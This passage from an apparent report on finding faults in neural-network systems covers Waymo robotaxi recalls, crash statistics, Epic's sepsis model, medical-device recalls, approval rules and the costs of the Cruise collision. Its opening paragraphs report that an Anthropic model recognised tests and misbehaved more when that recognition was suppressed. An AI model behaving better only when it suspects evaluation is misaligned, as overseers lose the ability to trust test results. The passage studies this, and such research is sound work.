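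Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders, like those in the auditing experiments, to compare the model's internal features at different stages of training. Features related to fake or suspicious situations had become stronger. When the researchers suppressed such features and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved more often in some conditions. Anthropic still considered the model better behaved than its predecessors, but could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

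The model's own remarks had already suggested that it recognised it was being tested, so a tester who saw only the outputs would have suspected this too. Steering the activations added evidence that this recognition could affect behaviour, even when the model didn't mention it. Testers could instead make the tests more realistic, but they can't be sure that a model which says nothing believes the situation is real. Steering also has a weakness, because suppressing a feature can disturb other parts of the model's behaviour.

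## Faults that came to light in use: robotaxis and medical AI

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough to show what people can measure well by observing a system in use and what they discover only late. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Nine months earlier the total was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, and Waymo's fleet has now almost reached that distance.

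### Crash rates

Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, which are more common and easier to compare. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on its safety page.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
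| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent. Even an 85 per cent reduction would be a large improvement.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would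 still be about 74 per cent.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it after 56.7 million miles of driving (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). Outsiders can check the results because the crash reports are public and Waymo offers its mileage data for download. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk and tired drivers, so it represents ordinary traffic rather than a careful, sober driver. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in November 2025.

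The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

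The IIHS results vary more between cities than Waymo's. IIHS found that the crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap may arise partly because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and partly because Waymo adjusts for the districts where it drives. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's figure.

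IIHS criticizes the reporting system more than the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Crash counts can easily mislead without mileage. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

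Robotaxis with a low crash rate can still have serious faults. If one drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the incident isn't counted in the crash figures.

### Three recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles files a recall report with NHTSA, even if it has already fixed the defect with a software update. Waymo filed three such reports between December 2025 and July 2026: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway work zones.

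| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Stopped school bus, when the car concludes that it is in a priority vehicle's way | Flooded lane on a higher-speed road | Closed ramp or lane, sometimes with other hazards that the car puts first |
| Release that introduced the fault | 20 August 2025 | Not given; affected systems date back to March 2022 | Not given; affected systems date back to March 2022 |
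| First failure listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026, followed by 12 more |
| Who noticed | Waymo's monitoring; a television station and a school district reported similar failures | Waymo acted the same day; first observer not given | Waymo's safety committee reviewed the events; first observer not given |
| Time to discovery | 6 to 10 weeks | Unknown, possibly up to four years | Unknown; about five months after public freeway rides began |
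| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Remedy | New software, 5–17 November 2025 | Weather restrictions and map changes from 20 April 2026; final remedy still in development in May | Freeway restrictions, then new software, 16–29 June 2026 |

WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) called the June recall the company's fourth in 28 months. But NHTSA's files contain four earlier recalls from the preceding 13 months alone, including one in May 2025 of 1,212 vehicles over software that could make them hit roadway barriers.

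The barrier recall covered software released before 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo therefore filed the recall six months after it first released software without the fault.

### The school-bus fault

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

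The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later identified it as the first known failure from the new fault.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast a video in September of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on this one case. The school district in Austin documented 19 more cases. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus.

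In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often and traced the problem to a change in the prediction software. People outside the company had reported failures but could not have identified this cause. Their reports brought in the regulator and supplied cases that did not depend on Waymo's judgement of what had gone wrong.

NHTSA noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding 2 million a week, and concluded that there had probably been similar incidents before. If Waymo is right that this behaviour appeared only with the August release, it could not have shown up in those 100 million miles. The whole fleet drove only about 9 million miles between the release and the first known failure, and for most of that time only some of the cars had the new software.

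Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix before its next regular update, and every car had it by 17 November. The company attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, but Austin alone had issued 20 since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). At least eight of these must have had another cause or fallen outside Waymo's count, so the citations may reflect more than one fault.

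The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were getting on and off buses, and said Waymo refused. The district released videos of the violations on 1 December, and Waymo announced the recall four days later, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo said that since the update its cars had done better around school buses than human drivers.

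### After the repair

The failures continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the American transport accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers could therefore be true even though its cars broke the law.

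In this case the car had behaved cautiously and a person made the mistake, so no analysis of the network alone would have revealed it. Testers would have had to examine the whole service, for instance by sending remote workers recorded scenes with known answers and counting their errors.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair had worked. Most of the recorded incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

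These two statements are compatible if the later failures were concentrated in the winter. Waymo's statement is also evidence of a large drop in violations. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025, and there were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, so the old rate would have produced about 30 citations. Waymo's count of zero gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. This assumes that Austin's cameras and enforcement stayed the same and that Waymo's count is complete.

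### Whether a systematic search could have found the conflict

The school-bus fault is a good test case for systematic analysis because the wrong behaviour, driving past a school bus while its stop arm is out, was easy to define. Nobody had foreseen that a change in prediction would make the car do this.

Engineers could have looked for the conflict before there was any software to test, by comparing driving rules in pairs. One rule required the car to wait for a school bus and another required it to get out of a school bus's way, so a reviewer who compared them would have had to ask which took priority. Checking every pair would take a lot of work, because 100 rules form 4,950 pairs, most of which never conflict in practice. The reviewer could check only pairs that apply to the same kind of road user and demand opposite movements. This method works only for written rules, not for habits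 that a network has learned from examples.

Replaying old recordings would have been a more direct test. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles has presumably encountered many school buses. Engineers could have run the old and new releases on the same recordings and looked for scenes where only the new one moved off. Lee and colleagues compared two aircraft systems in a similar way. If the new release drove on in one encounter out of 100, 300 recorded encounters would have given a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Other road users in a recording can't react to the new software, but this usual problem with replay is smaller here because the bus is standing still.

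Engineers could have verified the part of the software that chooses between the two rules without verifying the prediction network. They could have proved that, for any prediction about blocking the bus, the car stays still whenever it has detected an active stop arm. That would have ruled out this fault and every similar one caused by a bad prediction. It would not have helped if the car failed to recognise the stop arm, or if a remote worker told it that there was none.

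Logging one intermediate signal might have been enough to catch this fault. If the software records each time it classifies the car as blocking a priority vehicle, a sudden rise in that count after a release is a warning, even before any car passes a bus. This logging requires access to the car's internal signals but not to the network's weights or activations.

All these suggestions benefit from hindsight. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Waymo skipped such checks or ran them with too few of the right scenes. The case does show that ordinary methods can be capable of finding a fault that surprises the public. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September incident an "edge case".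 The unusual part was in the software, since stopped school buses are a daily sight in American cities.

### Floods and work zones

The other two recalls concern conditions that Waymo had thought of. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The fault was in the decision to continue, so a test that checked only whether the car detected the water would have missed it. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* links the recall to severe weather in San Antonio.

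That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places with a flood risk. Such restrictions are quick to introduce because they change where the cars go without changing how they drive, but they depend on forecasts and maps. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

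Waymo had also foreseen trouble with freeway work zones. When it opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. In Hollander's terms, the work-zone fault was an expected bug, because the engineers suspected this kind of trouble but not how often the cars would mishandle work zones.

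Thirteen cars drove into work zones: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. In Phoenix they passed ramp closure signs, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they drove between cones marking a closed lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

These failures were far from independent, because a single closure can cause every robotaxi that reaches it to fail until someone intervenes. A fleet can therefore go months without a failure and then have seven in a day. The 13 failures may be little more useful than three independent observations for estimating how common the trigger is.

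Waymo updated the software in June and went back to the freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states as well.

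On 19 November, the company filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still unfinished. Citing the filing, the car news site AutoSpies reports in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles and that there were eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It is hard to say whether the June repair failed or the cars had a second, similar fault. Frankl and colleagues argued that engineers can only tell one fault from another by the repair that removes it, and engineers don't yet have a repair that removes this fault.

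Waymo filed another recall the same day for intersections where police officers direct traffic. In May 2026, a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

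A simulator search could plausibly have found this last fault. Every element is ordinary, and the fault depends on timing. An officer signals a stop, and then a passing lorry hides the officer for a few seconds. Adaptive stress testing is designed to try such sequences. The simulator would need to include officers who direct traffic by hand, and the oracle would need a rule that an order to stop remains in force when the officer is out of sight.

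Federal agencies have also investigated failures that did not lead directly to a recall. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing, behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic laws, and closed it once Waymo had updated its software. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened inquiries after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla's Cybercab came under investigation one day after its launch in Austin. Opening an inquiry does not establish fault, and publicity as well as danger affects when agencies open one.

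### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Anyone with a camera can film a robotaxi passing a school bus, but failures of medical software are often much harder to see. If a program gives a patient a low risk score and the patient later falls ill, the doctors may never consider the score a mistake.

The best-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic sells electronic health records, and hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported that it performed poorly. The model was a logistic regression, not a neural network, but that did not affect how long the problem stayed hidden.

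Wong and colleagues checked the scores the model had calculated for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan against which patients had developed sepsis.

| At the alert threshold the hospital used | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own documents had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

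The researchers looked for failures instead of waiting for someone to report them. They used patients from ordinary practice, as road testing uses ordinary traffic, but checked every case against an independent oracle, including those in which the model raised no alert. This let them count the misses. A hospital that reviewed only the alerts would have found the false alarms but not the 1,709 patients who never triggered one.

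The choice of oracle was also disputed. Hospitals define the start of sepsis in different ways, and a model trained on one definition will do worse when judged by another. Epic later overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, STAT reported in 2022.

A high accuracy figure for a whole hospital stay can be misleading. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Part of the model's apparent skill came from data that doctors generate once they already suspect sepsis, such as orders for tests and treatment, and a prediction that arrives after that point is of little use.

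### Recalls of medical AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

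The recalls were concentrated among devices for which the companies had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of performance on patients. Many AI devices reach the market without such a test because the FDA can clear a device for closely resembling an older product. The pattern fits the idea that clinical studies would have caught the problems behind early recalls sooner.

These figures don't prove that skipping validation leads to recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. They may skip validation more often, or they may sell more devices and have more users who report problems. A recall can also concern a cable or a screen rather than the device's AI. And the 6.3 per cent of devices recalled is not the share with faults, since many had been on sale for only a short time and faults in a device that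 hardly anyone uses are rarely noticed.

### What the public record leaves out

The public record leaves out faults whose triggers have not yet occurred. If a fault causes one failure in a billion miles, a fleet that drives 271 million miles has a 24 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, assuming the software stays the same throughout. Waymo's failures with school buses, floods and police officers all involved conditions found in the cities where its cars already drive. Waymo points out that those cities have hardly any snow, so its record there contains almost nothing about faults triggered by snow.

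Recall reports also leave out faults that developers find and repair before release, because those faults never cause a public failure. Suppose a company's software has 100 serious faults before release, and simulation and other tests catch 95 of them. The public will learn about some of the remaining five, each from an incident on the road. Someone who studied only the recall reports would conclude that road use finds all the faults and systematic analysis finds none, although analysis found 95 of the 100.

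The same gap makes it hard to compare companies. A long list of recalls may mean that a company tests badly, or that it drives more miles, monitors its cars more closely or reports faults more readily. Developers could make the comparison fairer by publishing how many faults they found before each release, by which method, and how serious the faults were. Even then, each company would decide for itself what counts as one fault.

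## Time and cost under approval rules

Developers rarely publish the faults they find before release, but approval authorities can ask to see some of that evidence. In 2026, car and aircraft regulators were still writing the rules on what developers of neural networks must show them, and what they must show again after retraining. Those rules make some testing and analysis compulsory, and the rest depends on the developer's budget.

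### The UN rules for self-driving cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after release. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

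The most important document is the safety case, which the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A manufacturer might claim that its car brakes in time for cyclists, argue that this holds everywhere in the operating domain, and support the argument with simulations, track tests and road tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that all three kinds of test are expected and that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

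Few people would foresee that traffic under a bridge could stop a car from detecting a cyclist on the bridge. A manufacturer could therefore have a thorough list of scenarios, pass the audit and still sell a car with this fault. The rules rely mainly on monitoring after release to protect against such faults, so members of the public may be the first to encounter them.

The authority can also run its own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, covers a European Commission proposal on how to choose the scenarios. The assessor may consider the description of the system, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case, and may run the tests in simulation. This is a good way to check the manufacturer's claims, but it is less likely to reveal a problem the manufacturer never thought of, because the assessor starts from the manufacturer's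 documents.

Earlier vehicle rules often set a fixed test with a pass mark. The new ones rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A fixed test would be cheaper, and its results would be easier to compare between companies, but developers could train a network to pass it. A safety case can cover far more situations, although its quality depends on how hard the manufacturer looked for problems and how well the assessor understands the argument.

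### Where the rules apply

The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These members approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

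By December 2026, neither version had changed what a manufacturer must do. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. However, the official treaty notice, United Nations (2026), gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to the draft, which the UN received on 28 July. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official of the UN working party who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

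The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles require documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, and they set criteria for judging simulator results, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator acts mainly through investigations and recalls. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft and explained that each country has to start its own process to adopt it. A country that decides not to adopt it has to notify the forum and give its reasons.

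### Inspection of internals is optional

NHTSA lists the main contents of the global regulation: how the car drives, how it interacts with its user, the manufacturer's safety management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after release. The list does not mention weights, activations or gradients. *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European car parts suppliers' association CLEPA, calls the rules "strictly technology-neutral"; CLEPA's experts helped draft them. A manufacturer may include an analysis of activations in its safety case or rely entirely on tests of what the car does.

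This neutrality is reasonable because the experiments with planted faults gave mixed results for white-box tools, and a rule that prescribed one of them would have forced companies to pay for a method that may not work on natural faults. Under neutral rules, however, a company will pay to inspect a network only if it expects some benefit.

The rules do require cars to store data, and CLEPA objects that storing too much would raise cloud costs and complicate the vehicles, but it gives no figures. As a rough example, if a network produces a million two-byte activations per image and processes ten images a second, a complete log fills 72 gigabytes an hour. Recording each time the software decides that it is blocking a priority vehicle would take almost no space, and might have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault. Regulators could therefore ask for a few well-chosen intermediate signals, rather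 than every activation, at little cost.

The working group has also left some subjects for later, including remote assistance, according to a list of future topics that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. In January 2026, a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A manufacturer can discuss such errors in its safety case, but the first version of the rules has no provisions specifically for them.

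### Three voluntary standards

Engineers also use industry standards, which are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the most relevant to unexpected behaviour. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera system was never good enough at recognising cyclists. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers then try to make known hazards acceptably rare and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

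UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Koopman, who had warned about the heavy tail of rare events, led the original drafting. Developers who follow it have to state what could prove their claims wrong and choose measurements that would show this after release. If a company assumes in its safety case that the planner misses one cyclist in 1,000, for example, it should keep measuring the actual rate. Measuring this would have exposed the problem in the CW-Net tests, where the planner missed every cyclist while the backup system stopped the car. UL 4600 sets no pass mark and leaves the test methods to the developer.

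ISO/PAS 8800 is newer and deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the specification covers properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it won't help an engineer choose between a sparse autoencoder and a gradient method.

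### What a new software version has to repeat

A document on AI in vehicle safety systems, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, treats every retrained network as a new version. The developer has to verify, validate and assess it again, then distribute it under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates. The document also rules out networks that keep learning while the car is in use.

It is less clear how much testing to repeat after an update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UN guidance that the forum discussed in 2023 recommended that AI updates should not significantly modify approved functions without renewed certification. It can be hard to judge which changes are significant. Waymo's August 2025 change to its prediction software, for example, was not meant to affect how its cars stopped for school buses. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group still lists "System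 updates and thresholds" as a future topic and has asked for time until January 2029 to draft amendments.

A lenient approval threshold would let through updates with serious side effects, while a strict one would delay repairs and expose people to known faults for longer. Regulators could reduce this conflict by asking developers to test every update on the same set of recorded scenes before release, and to do new road testing only where the old and new versions behave differently. But this works only for situations that someone has recorded.

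### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI device when it first applies for authorisation. The plan must state the possible changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it must still carry out the tests in the plan.

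Suppose a company plans to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners. It might commit to testing the software on at least 1,000 new patients and releasing the update only if it misses no more pneumonia cases than before. This avoids the delay of a second review, and the company can't choose an easier test after seeing the results. As in the UN rules, the evidence is mainly about performance and data, and the company doesn't have to explain individual weights.

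The procedure suits changes that a company can foresee. A repair for unexpected behaviour may fall outside the plan because nobody knew it would be needed. Older FDA guidance, from 2017, says that a change made only to return a device to its specification will probably not need a new application. This guidance helps when a programmer corrects a wrong formula, but it is harder to apply to a network that relied on metal tokens in the corners of X-rays, because the specification may never have mentioned the tokens.

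The FDA's own charges are a small part of the cost. In the 2025 financial year, the standard fee was $24,335 for clearing a device that resembles an older one and $540,783 for a full application for a high-risk device. These amounts don't include the clinical studies, the engineers' time or the sales lost during review. The smaller fee alone is unlikely to be what keeps companies from repeating a test on patients.

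### Aircraft: proposals and a late standard

DO-178C, a standard for conventional aircraft software, requires engineers to examine the inside of a program. They must trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code and that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. This reveals little about a neural network, because its behaviour comes from its weights rather than its code.

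A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards, has been working on a standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025 it planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025)). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The committee plans supporting material and a paper on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

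The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been drafting its own requirements. It proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to the different areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance, with comments due by 12 August.

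In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised what it expects of applicants. They have to define the system's operating domain, show that the training data represent that domain, test the network's robustness, keep each version under control and explain how they will detect unexpected behaviour in service. The amount of evidence should rise with the risk and with how much people rely on the system.

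EASA asks for more explanation than the UN car rules require, but what it asks for is the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand what the system does and where its limits lie. A developer might provide this without interpreting any activations. EASA also asks for evidence of robustness, where formal verification has a clearer role. A proof that small measurement errors cannot change an ACAS Xu network's advice would be direct evidence, whereas someone would still need to connect a map of the network's activations to a safety claim.

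Under the paper's rule for development tools, a tool may not need official qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A language model could therefore suggest faults without first being proven reliable, as long as engineers confirm them. A developer who wanted to use the model's failure to find faults as evidence of safety would need much stronger proof that it works, since nobody can check a fault that the model didn't report.

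### What one collision cost Cruise

Discovering a fault after deployment can be expensive, as it was for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also struck her. After the car stopped, its software classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

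California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision.

| Consequence | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Job cuts | About 900, a quarter of the staff | December 2023 |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, according to press reports | $8–12 million | Reported May 2024 |
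| Fine from California's Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 2024 |
| NHTSA penalty for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| Federal criminal fine for a false report | $500,000 | November 2024 |

The fines and the settlement total between $10 million and $14 million, far less than the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the robotaxi business. The company stopped funding the business in December 2024 and said that this would save over $1 billion a year.

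Not all of the $10 billion can be counted as the cost of a software fault. General Motors said it left the market because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had also failed to tell regulators clearly that the car had dragged the woman. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other things. If the company had reported the dragging at once, it might have kept its permits or regained them sooner.

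In its recall report, Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower rate. More road testing before launch would therefore probably not have revealed the fault unless Cruise had driven tens of millions of miles.

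A systematic search would have had a better chance of finding the problem, and it would not have needed the network's weights. Engineers could have listed every kind of collision the car might have and asked whether moving afterwards could hurt somebody. They could then have simulated a pedestrian under the car and checked that the car stayed still. The sequence of events on the road was rare, but a designer could have asked at the start of the project what the car should do after hitting a person.

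### Whether late repairs cost a hundred times more

Software engineers often say that a fault costs up to a hundred times more to fix after release than at the start of a project. One source is Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which collected figures from large projects at companies including IBM and TRW, where Boehm worked. In these projects, correcting a requirements mistake after delivery could cost 100 times as much as correcting it during the requirements phase. For small projects, Boehm gave a ratio of only about 4 to 6.

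A popular chart attributes similar numbers to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigated such claims in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, traced the reference to training course notes and could not find a study behind them. Boehm's data were real, but they came from the 1970s, when correcting an error could mean rewriting documents, repeating manual tests and sending tapes to customers.

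Averages like Boehm's can also mislead because faults found late may differ from those found early. If reviewers quickly catch the simple mistakes, those left at release will tend to be harder to understand. They would have been harder to repair at any stage, so the delay would not account for all of the difference in cost.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested whether software problems take longer to resolve when they are left until later phases of a project. They used records from 171 projects between 2006 and 2014, in which developers had noted when each problem arose, when they removed it and how long that took. Problems resolved in later phases did not take consistently or substantially longer than those resolved soon after they appeared.

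The teams in this study all used the same disciplined method, with regular reviews and careful records, so the result may not hold for less organised teams. They were also mostly writing ordinary programs. The study measured developers' time but not injuries, lost customers or suspended permits, which made up nearly all of the harm in Cruise's case.

Software updates over the internet make installing a repair much cheaper. Waymo's recall for freeway work zones covered 3,871 vehicles. If each had needed a workshop visit at an assumed $200, the visits would have cost about $770,000. Remote updates don't reduce the cost of investigating the fault, retraining the network or testing the new version, and they can't undo collisions that happened before the repair.

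Remote updates shorten the time during which a known fault can hurt people. Waymo updated every car within 18 days of deciding to repair the school-bus fault. But remote updates also spread new faults faster, and most of Waymo's fleet had got the school-bus fault from an earlier update. A company that tests less because repairs have become cheap may therefore lose more than it saves.

The claim that software costs a hundred times more to fix after release is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on testing neural networks. Changing the software may cost hardly any more after release, but the failure that reveals the fault can cost anything from a few hours of an engineer's time to the whole business.

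### A cost comparison for one rare fault

A developer can make the decision more explicit by calculating

expected cost = cost of searching + cost of checking false reports + probability of a miss × cost of field discovery.

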